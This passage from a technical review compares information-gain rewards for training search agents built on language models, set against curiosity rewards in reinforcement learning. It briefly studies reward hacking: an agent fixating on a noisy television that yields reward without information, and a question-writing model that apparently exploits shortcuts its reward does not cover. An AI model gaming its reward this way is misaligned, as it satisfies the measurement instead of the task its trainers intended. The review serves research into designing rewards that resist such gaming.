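Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that a higher gain reduces the errors that build up over several turns. They assume that a hidden, abstract reasoning step lies behind each thought and query the policy writes. The *information loss* of a turn is the entropy of this hidden step given the written text. It is zero if the text determines the step, and large if many steps could have produced the same text. The "snowball error" is the sum of these losses before the final answer.

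The first step of the argument uses a theorem by Gan and colleagues (2025), which sets a minimum for the probability of a wrong answer:

P(wrong) ≥ (average information loss − C) / log(number of possible answers − 1),

where C is a small constant. The second step introduces an assumption. The expected gain of a turn is at most f(information loss), where f is a convex function that never increases. A convex function on a bounded range lies on or below the straight line between its endpoints, so f(x) ≤ M − βx for some constants M and β. Adding this up over the T − 1 turns before the answer and rearranging gives

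total information loss ≤ ((T − 1)M − total gain) / β.

A higher total gain thus lowers the maximum possible information loss, and a lower information loss reduces the minimum error rate.

The theorem follows by simple algebra from the assumption that muddled reasoning limits the gain. That assumption is the point in question, so the theorem cannot independently support the link between reward and reasoning quality. A vague query may have a high gain despite a large information loss if the search engine guesses what the agent needs. The assumption as stated also allows f to be constant, which makes β zero and the bound uninformative.

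Even if the assumption holds, the first inequality gives only a minimum error rate, and the actual rate can be far above it. Lowering the minimum therefore makes good performance possible but doesn't ensure it. For example, an agent with perfectly clear reasoning can still misread a document or find a false one.

Experiments are a better test of the link. The entropy of the reference answer fell further between the question and the last search under IGPO than under GRPO, but this is close to what IGPO rewards. An experiment on questions that both agents had answered correctly is more informative. Wang and colleagues removed the final answers and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer them from the written reasoning alone. It succeeded on 92.0% of the IGPO traces and 89.0% of the GRPO traces for the 7B models, and on 94.6% and 91.2% for the 3B models. The reasoning that led to correct answers was thus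 somewhat more complete after training with the information-gain reward. The experiment did not cover reasoning that led to wrong answers.

### Comparing each search with others at the same turn

Chen and colleagues blame their weak IGPO results on how the method normalizes and adds up the gains. The first search usually brings a large gain because the agent starts with no documents. Suppose first searches gain 1.0 on average and second searches gain 0.2. A second search that gains 0.5 is above average for its position, but its normalized gain is negative because 0.5 is below the overall mean of 0.6.

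A²TGPO compares each gain only with gains at the same turn in other trajectories for the same question. This assumes that agents at the same turn are in similar situations, which becomes less true as the trajectories diverge. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the similarity between the agents' contexts fell from 0.86 at the first turn to 0.42 at the fifth. If only one trajectory reaches a turn, the method sets the gain for that turn to zero and relies on the outcome reward.

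Summing later gains also makes the totals for early turns in long trajectories vary more, because they have more terms. If the terms are independent, the standard deviation of a sum of n terms grows with √n, so a sum of nine gains varies three times as much as a single gain. A²TGPO divides the sum by √n and then adds the outcome reward. It also adjusts clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can shift the policy's probabilities, so that the limit is looser for turns with a high gain and tighter for turns with a low gain.

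With Qwen3-4B on multi-hop questions, the changes had the following effects.

| Method | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.02 |
| IGPO | 44.88 |
| IGPO with normalization by turn | 46.27 |
| … and rescaled sums | 46.71 |
| … and adaptive clipping (A²TGPO) | 48.06 |

Normalizing by turn makes up the loss relative to GRPO, but most of the advantage over GRPO comes from the clipping. On multi-hop questions, A²TGPO scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the best competing method for each of the three models.

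### A frozen scoring model for reading evidence

In IGPO, the scoring model changes with every update, so the same document can earn a different reward later in training. *CIGPO* scores with a frozen copy of the original model, which GRPO already keeps in memory when it penalizes drift from that model. Its task is simpler than web search, since the agent chooses numbered passages from a fixed collection and has at most three turns per question. The agent receives the gain from each passage it reads as a reward. The method normalizes gains and outcome rewards separately but does not add later rewards to earlier turns. The weight of the gain rises from 0.1 to 0.3 during training so that the model can first learn the output format.

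The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 1,000 training questions from HotpotQA and only two trajectories per question. After 50 steps, GRPO and the gain-based method had nearly the same F1, at 0.430 and 0.429. GRPO's share of outputs with a broken format then rose from 21% at step 50 to 90.5% at step 100 and 100% at step 150, and its F1 fell to zero. Every trajectory now received the same penalty of −2, so the advantages were zero and the policy could not recover. The gain-based run reached an F1 of 0.518 at step 200.

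The two methods performed equally well while both worked, so the main benefit was stable training. GRPO is unusually fragile with two trajectories per question, because the advantage is zero whenever their rewards are equal. *CIGPO* acknowledges that the small groups may have contributed to the collapse, and that another reward that varied between trajectories might also have prevented it. The paper reports one run per method and does not test the components separately. Exact match also fell from 0.242 at step 100 to 0.150 at step 200 while F1 rose, so the later answers overlapped more with the reference answers but matched them exactly less often. The gain also gave no direct incentive to finish properly, and trajectories with a broken format had a higher mean total gain (2.97) than correctly formatted trajectories with wrong answers.

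### Correcting a teacher after the search

Li and colleagues use the gain in distillation, where a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student carries out its own searches, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. If the teacher assigns a token a higher probability than the student did, training reinforces it. This gives feedback on every token, but the feedback on a query depends only on the text before it, not on what the search returns. In one example, the student's Japanese query about free admission to an art museum scored −1.54 because the teacher would have phrased it differently, even though the student's query found the evidence and the teacher's preferred query did not.

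Li and colleagues analysed 300 trajectories from a 2B student to see how common this is, using the teacher as the scoring model for the gain. The teacher's feedback and the gain had opposite signs for 43.7% of the queries. The feedback was also badly distributed. First searches accounted for 51.1% of the total gain (ignoring its sign) but only 18.0% of the tokens, while the long final answers contained 47.6% of the tokens.

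Their method corrects both problems. It gives every turn nearly the same weight regardless of length, with up to 10% more for turns with large gains or losses. It also adds a multiple of the gain to the feedback on the query, split equally among the query's tokens. This added term starts at zero and grows during training. When the full term was applied from the start, the untrained student's many negative gains discouraged searching in general, and trajectories shortened from 6.06 to 5.29 turns in 40 steps.

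On six benchmarks of search with images and text, the 2B student averaged 49.4% correct answers, against 46.0% with either ordinary distillation or IGPO. The 4B student reached 55.0%, against 53.3% with distillation and 53.0% with IGPO, close to its 8B teacher's 56.1%. Tests of the components on one benchmark, MMSearch, show that not all of the improvement comes from the information gain.

| Training of the 2B student | Accuracy on MMSearch (%) |
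|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.7 |
| Equal weight for every turn | 58.3 |
| … with extra weight for large gains or losses | 60.0 |
| … and the gain added to query feedback | 62.0 |

Equal weights, which don't require computing the gain, account for 2.6 of the 6.3 points. The next 1.7 points are a surprisingly large effect for weights that differ by at most 10%, and may partly reflect chance. Retrieval rates are more direct evidence that the queries improved. By step 40, 39.1% of trajectories had retrieved the annotated evidence, compared with 34.1% under ordinary distillation, with almost the same number of searches. Scoring by the teacher made each training step 11.6% longer, a much larger overhead than Wang and colleagues estimate for IGPO, but the student needs no extra computation once trained.

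Li and colleagues also checked how well the sign of the gain predicts whether the final answer is correct. After a first search with a positive gain, the agent answered correctly 87.5% of the time. For later searches, a positive gain was followed by a correct answer only 54.3% of the time, but a negative gain was followed by a wrong answer 85.7% of the time. They suggest that small rises late in a trajectory are mostly noise from the agent checking what it already knows.

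*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) also rewards the change from one turn to the next, but it does not use the answer's probability, which it describes as potentially unreliable. One model searches, and after each turn another writes an answer from the evidence collected so far. The searcher's reward is the change in that answer's score. This measures actual answers but requires generating one after every search. If the score only records right or wrong, a document earns no reward when it makes the correct answer more likely but the second model still answers incorrectly.

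## Choosing what the document is compared with

Every gain is measured against a *comparison context*, the text that stands for "without the document". IGPO uses the agent's context at the end of the previous turn. Researchers have tried several others, and each changes what the gain measures.

| Comparison context | What a positive gain means |
|---|---|
| Previous turn | The whole turn, including the agent's thought and query, made the answer more probable |
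| No documents | The documents helped, or the extra text alone changed the probability |
| Random documents from other questions | The documents helped more than unrelated text of similar length |
| Poorly ranked documents for the same query | The search engine's best results helped more than its worst |
| Strongest shortcut | The full evidence helped more than any of the easier routes to the answer |

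The choice of comparison can change a reward considerably. In the Wundt example, the answer's log-probability rose from −2.07 after the first search to −0.41 after the second, so comparing with the previous turn gives the second search a gain of 1.66. Liang and colleagues instead kept the agent's second thought and its query "Wilhelm Wundt father" in the comparison context, and replaced only what came after them with unrelated text. This gave a log-probability of −1.15, which reduces the gain to 0.74. The other 0.92 nats were present without the second passage and probably came from the thought and query, which narrow the task to finding Wundt's father, whom the first passage had already named.

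The larger number is reasonable for a reward meant to cover the whole turn, since working out what to look for is part of the agent's job. Liang and colleagues want to judge the query by the documents it returned, and they object that IGPO mixes reasoning, querying and retrieval.

### Replacing the documents with random ones

In IG-Search, the method of Liang and colleagues, the agent writes a short summary of the documents after each search. To score a search, the program first computes the log-probability of the reference answer given everything up to and including that summary. It then replaces the documents and the summary with a pair from a random search for another question in the same training batch. All earlier turns stay as they were, as do the current thought and query. The program does this three times, averages the three log-probabilities and subtracts:

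gain = ℓ(real) − [ℓ(random 1) + ℓ(random 2) + ℓ(random 3)] / 3,

where ℓ is again the average log-probability per token of the reference answer.

In the single-search version of the Wundt question, the gain is −1.82 − (−3.54) = 1.72 nats per token. The program multiplies this by 0.3, which gives 0.52, and divides the result equally among the tokens of the query. If the query has six tokens, the advantage of each rises by 0.086. Every other token keeps the advantage that GRPO gave to the whole trajectory. (Before this step, the program sets small gains to zero, shrinks negative ones and compresses very large ones.)

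The method can therefore distinguish between searches even when every attempt fails. In the group that failed to name the director of the 1994 Best Picture winner, the search for that year's winner had a gain of 1.58, and the vague search for "best picture movies" had a gain of 0.08. Only the first gain passes the filter, so only that query gets a bonus.

Averaging over three replacements reduces the effect of an unlucky draw. The trained agent reached an average exact match of 0.421 with one replacement and 0.430 with three, and using more than three brought no further improvement. The additional scoring lengthened a training step by 6.4%, from 236 to 251 seconds. This overhead is far larger than Wang and colleagues estimate for IGPO, because the model has to read several altered contexts for every search.

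### Which comparison trained the best agent

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with four comparison contexts and without any gain reward. The table gives average exact match on the seven question sets that Wang and colleagues used.

| Comparison context | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Random documents and summary | 0.430 |
| Random documents, original summary kept | 0.428 |
| Poorly ranked documents for the same query | 0.414 |
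| Empty: documents and summary removed | 0.403 |
| No gain reward | 0.403 |

With the empty context, the gain reward brought no improvement. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in length. Removing the documents takes away their information, but it also shortens the text and changes the position of everything after them. A language model may give an answer a different probability just because several hundred words separate it from the question. Random documents have about the same length and format as the real ones, so subtraction should remove most of this effect. The empty context did worst on multi-hop questions, where Liang and colleagues argue that the bias builds up over several searches.

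A constant bias would do more harm in IG-Search than in IGPO. IGPO subtracts the group's mean gain, which removes any amount shared by all searches. IG-Search adds the gain directly to the advantage, so if extra text of any kind raised the answer's probability, every search would get a bonus.

The experiment fits this account but does not test it directly. A direct test would score the same answers with random documents and with no documents, and compare the scores. The settings may also have favoured random documents. For example, IG-Search discards small gains, and the comparison context affects how many searches lose their reward as a result. If Liang and colleagues chose the settings while using random documents, the other contexts were at a disadvantage. This could also contribute to the weaker result for poorly ranked documents, which they attribute to topical overlap. The worst results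 for a query about Wundt may still be about psychology, so they contrast less with the best results.

Their test did not include the previous turn. They compare their F1 scores with IGPO's published scores at the 3B size (0.518 against 0.489), but the two methods used different search engines, training questions and numbers of attempts, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of the comparison context.

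### Accuracy at two model sizes

The closest baseline for IG-Search is AutoRefine, which uses the same summaries and outcome rewards but no information-gain reward. MR-Search lets the agent reflect on earlier attempts, and GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state in different trajectories. "Base" models have only been pre-trained on text, while "instruct" models have also been trained to follow instructions.

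| Method | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRefine (base) | 0.405 | 0.455 |
| MR-Search (base) | 0.414 | 0.460 |
| GiGPO (instruct) | 0.421 | 0.472 |
| IG-Search (base) | 0.430 | 0.476 |
| IG-Search (instruct) | 0.430 | 0.479 |

Liang and colleagues repeated the 3B base runs of AutoRefine and IG-Search with three random seeds. AutoRefine averaged 0.405 and IG-Search 0.430, with standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.005, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the improvement. They also report p < 0.01 from a paired test across the seven question sets, but this mainly shows that the improvement is consistent across sets. IG-Search's advantage over AutoRefine was 3.5 points for a 1.5B model and 2.1 to 2.5 points for 3B, 7B and 14B models. IG-Search also used fewer searches on questions that need only one fact, averaging 1.3 against AutoRefine's 2.0.

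GiGPO beat IG-Search on one set, Bamboogle, scoring 0.641 against 0.424 with the 3B instruct models and 0.689 against 0.560 at 7B. Bamboogle has only 125 questions but counts for a seventh of the average. Without it, IG-Search's average lead at 3B rises from 0.9 points to 4.7.

A later replication casts doubt on GiGPO's Bamboogle figures. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, retrained GiGPO and obtained only 27.2% on Bamboogle at 3B and 39.2% at 7B. Their results on the other six sets were within about three points of those Liang and colleagues list. Such a large discrepancy on a single set suggests that the teams evaluated it differently, although the retrained agents were also trained on fewer questions. If the lower figures are right, IG-Search's lead over GiGPO is larger than the published averages indicate.

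### Credit for the agent's own writing

IG-Search replaces the summary along with the documents, so the gain also includes the effect of what the policy wrote about them. The two versions of the Wundt example have the same first query and passage but different summaries. In the single-search version, the summary names Maximilian Wundt as the father, and the gain is 1.72. In the two-search version, the first summary mentions only Wilhelm Wundt, and the gain is 1.52. The random replacements and the wording of the thought also differ slightly, so the summary may not account for the whole difference of 0.20. But the reward for a query evidently can depend on the summary the policy writes after the search, so a careless summary can reduce the reward for a good query.

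The consequences are limited because the bonus goes only to the query's tokens. The gain does not directly train the policy to put the answer in its summaries, though a separate part of the outcome reward does.

Keeping the original summary in the comparison context would separate the effect of the documents from that of the writing. But if the summary already contains the answer, the documents add little to it, and the gain of a successful search falls towards zero. The variant still reached 0.428, although smaller gains should weaken the training signal. Liang and colleagues conclude that the content of the summary hardly matters. This holds for the accuracy of the trained agents, but two rewards can produce equally accurate agents while scoring individual searches differently.

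Wang, Wang and colleagues exclude all of the agent's writing from the calculation. Their scoring model, a frozen copy of the current policy, is given only the question and the documents retrieved so far, without duplicates and in a fixed order. The gain of a search is the change in the answer's score when the new documents from that search are added. An agent cannot raise this score by hinting at the answer in its thoughts, and a search that returns only documents already retrieved has a gain of exactly zero. However, the scoring model must infer how the documents relate to the question without help from the agent's reasoning.

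Their best version raised average exact match from 37.2% with GRPO to 38.2% for the 3B model, and from 37.8% to 42.6% for the 7B model. The main experiments don't show how much hiding the agent's writing from the scoring model contributed, because they instead vary how the gains are added up and which tokens receive them.

The two teams also disagree about where to add the reward.

| Tokens that receive the gain | Liang and colleagues | Wang, Wang and colleagues |
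|---|---|---|
| Query only | 43.0% | 35.3% |
| Query and preceding thought | 42.2% | 38.1% |
| All tokens of the trajectory | 41.3% | 36.4% |
| No gain reward | 40.3% | 37.2% |

Liang and colleagues argue that long thoughts dilute the signal. Wang, Wang and colleagues reply that the agent decides what to search for in its thought, and that rewarding the query alone separates the plan from its execution. Other differences between the methods could explain the conflict. For example, IG-Search divides a fixed bonus among the query's tokens, while the other method gives every token the full bonus and includes the gains of later searches.

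### Removing a turn from the finished trajectory

All the comparisons so far use only the text that existed when the search took place. *LOTAPO* (Zhu, Wu and Wang, 2026) computes the gain after the agent has finished searching. It scores the reference answer given all the turns, then replaces one turn, including its thought, query and documents, with a placeholder and scores the answer again. The gain is the difference between the two scores. This can reveal the value of an early document that becomes useful only in combination with a later one. The calculation leaves out the agent's final answer, which would reveal what the agent had concluded.

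The method has the opposite problem with redundant evidence. If two searches find the same fact, removing either one changes little, so both may receive almost no credit. Later turns can also repeat what an earlier one found. If the program deletes the first search in the Wundt example, the second query still contains Wilhelm Wundt's name. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not capture interactions between turns.

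On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, under otherwise identical conditions, changing only IGPO's comparison raised average exact match from 0.273 to 0.285. Subtracting the group mean changes the sign of some gains, and a filter that ignores those gains raised the score to 0.282 with IGPO's original comparison and 0.326 with the new one. Most of the improvement therefore required both the new comparison and the filter, and the effect of the comparison alone was small enough to be chance.

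A document's value on its own can be a poor guide to its value within a trajectory. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) gave single documents to a reader that otherwise had only the question, and measured how much its answers improved over those it gave from memory. It also removed documents from an agent's trajectory and checked whether the agent then gave a worse final answer or needed more turns. The first measurement did not predict the second. For example, a document that names only an intermediate person may be useless to the reader but indispensable to the agent.

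Another option is to mask the evidence and measure how sensitive the policy is to it. But rewarding sensitivity to arbitrary retrieved content can make a policy depend more on unhelpful evidence, according to *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026).

### Comparing the full evidence with the strongest shortcut

None of these comparisons shows whether the agent needed all the documents it found. This matters when generating training questions, because a question meant to require three documents is of little use if one is enough. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gain to reward the model that writes the questions. A second model, the solver, learns to answer them by searching, and the two take turns training without any human-written questions.

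An earlier method, Dr. Zero, rewarded the question writer for questions that were difficult for the solver. Qian and colleagues reproduced it with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and examined 20,201 questions labelled as requiring several steps. The model had written all but one of them without searching, and 96.4% of the answers were already in the passage it started from. Qwen3-4B skipped searching for 85% of such questions.

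Dr. Free supplies the steps in advance. A program selects a chain of related entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and finds a Wikipedia passage for each. One chain leads from Hugh Edwards to his book *Islands of Angry Ghosts*, then to the shipwreck *Batavia* and finally to Australia. The question writer used it to ask in which country the shipwreck discussed in Edwards's book is located. The reward starts from

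g = ℓ(all passages) − the highest ℓ under any shortcut.

The shortcuts are no passage, the starting passage alone, the top three results of a single search with the whole question, and each later passage in the chain by itself. The program sets negative gains to zero and caps positive ones at 3. It gives the reward only if the question is well formed and has the intended answer, and if that answer does not depend on the starting passage alone. For one-step questions, it compares the retrieved passages with no passage.

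Two cases show why the comparison must include the strongest shortcut. For a question built on a chain from Lake Ontario to the Saint Lawrence, the gain was +1.42 when the program didn't include the starting passage among the shortcuts. The gain fell to −0.95 when the program included it, because that passage alone made the answer more probable than all the passages together did. For a chain from *Hypatima*, a genus of moths, to the Macquarie River, the gain was +9.75 without the single-passage shortcuts and −0.12 with them. Without those shortcuts in the comparison, this question would have earned almost the maximum reward even though one passage was enough to answer it.

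Qian and colleagues tested Dr. Free on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its solver's average exact match was 2.4 to 4.9 points higher than that of Dr. Zero's solver. Dr. Free scored 0.375 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, compared with 0.326 for Dr. Zero, and 0.401 with the 7B version, compared with 0.372. Most of the improvement came from multi-hop questions, and the 3B solver did slightly worse than Dr. Zero's on Natural Questions and PopQA. Three runs of Dr. Free averaged 0.371 at 3B and 0.401 at 7B, and every run scored higher than the single published result for Dr. Zero.

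The 3B model also shows how much depends on the reward and on the list of shortcuts.

| Training of the question writer | Solver's average exact match |
|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 0.375 |
| Without the single-search shortcut | 0.360 |
| Without the no-passage shortcut | 0.330 |
| Without the single-passage shortcuts | 0.321 |
| Without the starting-passage shortcut | 0.316 |
| Difficulty reward instead of the gain | 0.343 |
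| No training | 0.306 |

With the same chains, replacing the difficulty reward with the gain added 3.2 points. But leaving out any shortcut except the single search made the gain less effective than the difficulty reward. The question writer apparently learns to use whatever shortcut the reward doesn't cover, so the method depends on how complete its list of shortcuts is.

To check the questions themselves, Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o try to answer 100 from each method without seeing the reference answers. GPT-4o needed only one passage to answer 88% of Dr. Zero's questions, 51% of those written from the chains with the difficulty reward, and 5% of Dr. Free's. This is strong evidence that the reward suppresses the listed shortcuts, but a badly worded question would also pass the check, because GPT-4o could not answer it from one passage either. One published example is the ungrammatical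 question "Which family of the payload specialist that flew on STS-41-D?"

The full evidence is also longer than most of the shortcuts, so the length bias that Liang and colleagues describe could affect this gain too. The savings in time are clearer, because the program does not need repeated attempts by the solver to measure difficulty and the question writer no longer searches. Fifty updates of the 3B question writer took 0.82 hours instead of 7.88, and a complete round of training, including the solver, took 8.61 hours instead of 22.02.

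## How the reward relates to curiosity in reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues call their information gain an "intrinsic" reward. In reinforcement learning, this word normally describes a reward that an agent computes from its own predictions or learning, whether or not it succeeds at a task. An *extrinsic* reward comes from outside, for example from a game's score or a check of the final answer. Many agents learn from a weighted sum of the two, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write as

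reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward.

Intrinsic rewards are useful when success is rare. If an agent in a maze earns a point only at the exit, it learns nothing until it gets there by chance, but a reward for reaching unfamiliar rooms may lead it there. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games with no extrinsic reward, not even the game score. The better of two designs still outscored random play in 75% of the games. In Breakout, for example, a long run of hits leaves a complicated pattern of bricks that is hard to predict, so the intrinsic reward happens to favour good play.

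### Ways to reward learning

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two early versions in 1991. In both, the agent trains a *world model*, a network that predicts the next observation from the current situation and the chosen action. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the two rewards as

prediction error = e(w),

learning progress = e(w) − e(w′),

where e is the distance between the predicted and the actual observation, w stands for the model's parameters, and w′ for the parameters after one training step on that observation. Prediction error leads the agent to situations that its model cannot predict. Learning progress leads it to situations from which the model learns.

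Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, reward information gain about the world model. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the model's parameters instead of a single estimate, and its reward is the KL divergence between the distributions after and before an observation:

r = D(belief about w after ‖ belief about w before).

The average information gain over the possible observations is the mutual information between the next observation and the model's parameters. Calculating this exactly is infeasible for neural networks, so VIME approximates the belief about the parameters with a separate Gaussian for each one. Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on control tasks that gave a reward only at the goal, such as driving a car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal, and agents with a prediction-error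 reward also did poorly. Agents using VIME reached it in most cases.

The information-gain reward is closely related to Schmidhuber's later idea of rewarding an agent when its model becomes able to describe the agent's history more compactly. Houthooft and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, this improvement equals the divergence used for information gain with the two beliefs swapped. The two versions performed about equally well in their experiments.

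In a 2005 study of human attention, Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi called the divergence between beliefs after and before an observation *Bayesian surprise*. *VASE* (2019) describes VIME as an application of Bayesian surprise to reinforcement learning. It distinguishes this quantity from *surprisal*, −ln p(observation), which measures how improbable an observation was, not how much it changed the belief. According to *VASE*, rewards based on surprisal perform worse than VIME but are faster to compute.

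Deepak Pathak and colleagues returned to prediction error in 2017. An image contains many details that don't matter to the agent, so they measure the error on features φ of the observation instead of its pixels:

r = ‖predicted φ(next observation) − φ(next observation)‖².

The features come from a network that learns to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Ideally, they keep only the parts of the world that the agent can affect. (If the prediction is a Gaussian with fixed variance, the squared error is the surprisal apart from constants.)

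Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid predicting the future. A network f with fixed random parameters converts each observation x into a list of numbers, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce its output. The reward is the remaining error:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The error is small for observations like those the agent has already seen and large for new ones, so this reward measures novelty. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, the paper's best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

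### The noisy television

Suppose a maze contains a television showing white noise, and the agent's reward is its prediction error. As the model learns the corridors, the reward for visiting them falls, but the error at the television stays high because the next image is random. Soon the television yields more reward than anything else in the maze, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to stay in front of it. A better model does not solve the problem because, as Burda and colleagues point out in their large-scale study, even a perfect model has an expected error equal to the entropy of the next observation. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes staying at the television as reward hacking, since the policy maximizes the reward by watching images that have no value as information.

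Information gain does not have this flaw, because it counts only what the agent can still learn. For an agent that updates its beliefs correctly,

expected information gain = H(next observation) − average H(next observation | w).

The last term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the rules of the world. A television with a single pixel illustrates the difference. Each frame is white or black with equal probability, but the agent starts out treating every probability of white as equally likely. The table gives its rewards for the next frame after it has seen equal numbers of white and black frames.

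| Frames seen | Surprisal (nats) | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.193 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.0005 |

Before the first frame, 0.50 of the 0.69 nats of expected surprisal is noise that would remain even if the agent knew the pixel's probability, and the agent can learn only the other 0.19. After a hundred frames, the agent has little left to learn about the pixel, but the pixel's surprisal is still as high as it was at the start.

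Bhaskara and Wang reproduced the problem in a grid of 30 × 30 cells that each show an image of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half has a fixed image, while cells in the right half show a new random image at every visit. The agent starts on the border between the halves and moves one cell at a time for 35,000 steps, while a world model learns to predict each cell's image from the cell's position. The table gives the model's final average error on the 450 learnable cells, with the standard deviation over five runs. A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07.

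| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 ± 0.15 |
| Random network distillation on images | 6.84 ± 0.21 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 ± 0.79 |
| Learning progress over one step | 2.94 ± 0.40 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 ± 0.38 |
| Random network distillation on positions | 2.22 ± 0.11 |
| Prediction error minus learned noise level | 1.86 ± 0.08 |
| Prediction error minus true noise level | 1.74 ± 0.06 |

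When the reward was prediction error, the agent moved into the random half within a few thousand steps, and its model ended up predicting the learnable cells no better than one that always guesses 0.5. Random network distillation failed in much the same way when its input was the image, because every random image is new. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) also found that this reward was highest in front of a noisy television in a three-dimensional maze. When the input was the cell's position, which contains no noise, random network distillation did slightly better than random moves.

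One-step learning progress was less affected by the trap but still did worse than random moves. Bhaskara and Wang blame the noise in estimating progress from a single observation. The way they compute progress probably contributes too, because a training step on a random image usually lowers the error on that image without helping to predict the next one. The agent is then rewarded for progress it hasn't made. Their method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain in each cell after learning, and subtracts this from the current error. With that reward, the agent spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for random moves.

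This workshop experiment is small, and random movement is an unusually strong baseline in it because nothing blocks the way to the learnable cells. The poor result for visit counts is also hard to explain, since an agent that spreads its visits evenly should see plenty of both halves. More importantly, the experiment did not test VIME or any other reward based on information gain.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested two such rewards. Both train several world models and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. On pure noise, the models should all learn to predict the same average, so their disagreement vanishes. In three grid-world tasks with a television that the agent could trigger, success fell to almost zero with random network distillation and with prediction error on Pathak's features, while both disagreement methods kept succeeding. Pathak's features fail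 here because they ignore only noise that is unrelated to the agent, and this television's noise depends on the agent's action. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) also describes this problem.

These approximations protect against noise less completely than ideal information gain does. Joseph and colleagues call disagreement immune to noise by construction, yet the simpler of their two methods explored less of a maze once they added a television. In a car-control task, Hou and colleagues added an action that freezes the car and returns random observations. The share of positions and speeds that the agent reached fell from 91% to 61% with disagreement and from 91% to 13% with Pathak's features. Part of both declines may be due to time lost while the car was frozen. With a version of learning progress that uses a separate network to estimate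 the earlier error, the share started lower but fell less, from 77% to 67%.

### Four differences from the pointwise gain

The pointwise gain most closely resembles Schmidhuber's learning progress. If the error e is the surprisal, learning progress becomes

ln p(observation | w′) − ln p(observation | w),

the rise in the log-probability of what actually happened. The pointwise gain replaces the observation with the reference answer, and the training step with a document added to the context.

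| Reward | What the belief is about | Needs a reference answer | What changes | Fades with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | Next observation | No | Model's parameters | Yes, if estimated well |
| VIME | Parameters of the world model | No | Belief about those parameters | Yes |
| Prediction error | Next observation | No | Parameters, between visits | Only for predictable observations |
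| Random network distillation | Output of a fixed network | No | Parameters, between visits | Yes, for familiar observations |
| Pointwise gain | Answer to one question | Yes | Context only | Not necessarily |

Curiosity rewards are for learning how the world works, so an agent can earn them for learning things irrelevant to its task. Designers intend this because they hope the knowledge will be useful later. By contrast, the pointwise gain depends only on the probability of one answer, so a document full of new facts earns nothing if it leaves that probability unchanged.

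All these rewards compare a prediction with either the next observation or a reference answer. The environment supplies the observation, but somebody has to record the reference answer. Whether a reward needs a reference answer does not depend on what the belief is about. Yu and colleagues apply Bayesian surprise, which needs no reference answer, to a search agent's belief about the answer. In the earlier example with four possible answers, document A had the same divergence whichever answer was correct, but its pointwise gain was positive only if the first answer was correct. Bayesian surprise measures how far the belief moved, but checking whether it moved towards the correct answer requires the reference answer.

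Using a reference answer also protects the gain from the original noisy-television problem. A page of random text is hard to predict, but it should not raise the probability that the scoring model assigns to the correct answer, so the gain should be close to zero. In practice this depends on the scoring model, whose probabilities can also change with irrelevant features such as the length of the context.

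In curiosity-driven reinforcement learning, what the agent learns about the world is stored in a model's parameters and carries over to later episodes. But when a search agent reads a document, only its context changes. The context is empty at the start of the next attempt, so the same document can earn the same reward again.

When Houthooft and colleagues gave a VIME-style model unfamiliar data in the middle of training, the information gain rose sharply, then declined as the model learned to fit the data. A search agent's pointwise gain declines in a similar way within a single trajectory, because a fact already in the context adds little when the agent finds it again. Over the whole of training, the average gain can grow as better queries find better documents. It shrinks if the policy memorizes the answers to its training questions and also serves as the scoring model, since the answers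 are then probable before any search. If the scoring model is frozen, as in *CIGPO*, memorization by the policy does not change the gain for a given document.

Many curiosity methods also rescale their rewards during training, which partly hides the decline. VIME divides each information gain by a typical recent value, so an agent still gets a sizeable reward for whatever is least familiar to it. IGPO's normalization has a similar effect among the attempts at one question, giving the largest gain a clearly positive value even if all the gains are small.

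### Whether the reward is intrinsic

Wang and colleagues call their reward "intrinsic" to contrast it with rewards that come from an external judge or reward model. IGPO computes the reward from the policy's own probabilities, and no other model evaluates the search. The reward therefore depends on what the policy already believes. A policy that already knew the answer may earn nothing for finding a document that would tell another policy something new, just as a curiosity-driven agent earns nothing for revisiting a familiar room. With an exact-match reward, any policy earns 1 for a correct answer, whatever it believed before. IGPO needs no labels beyond those the outcome reward already requires.

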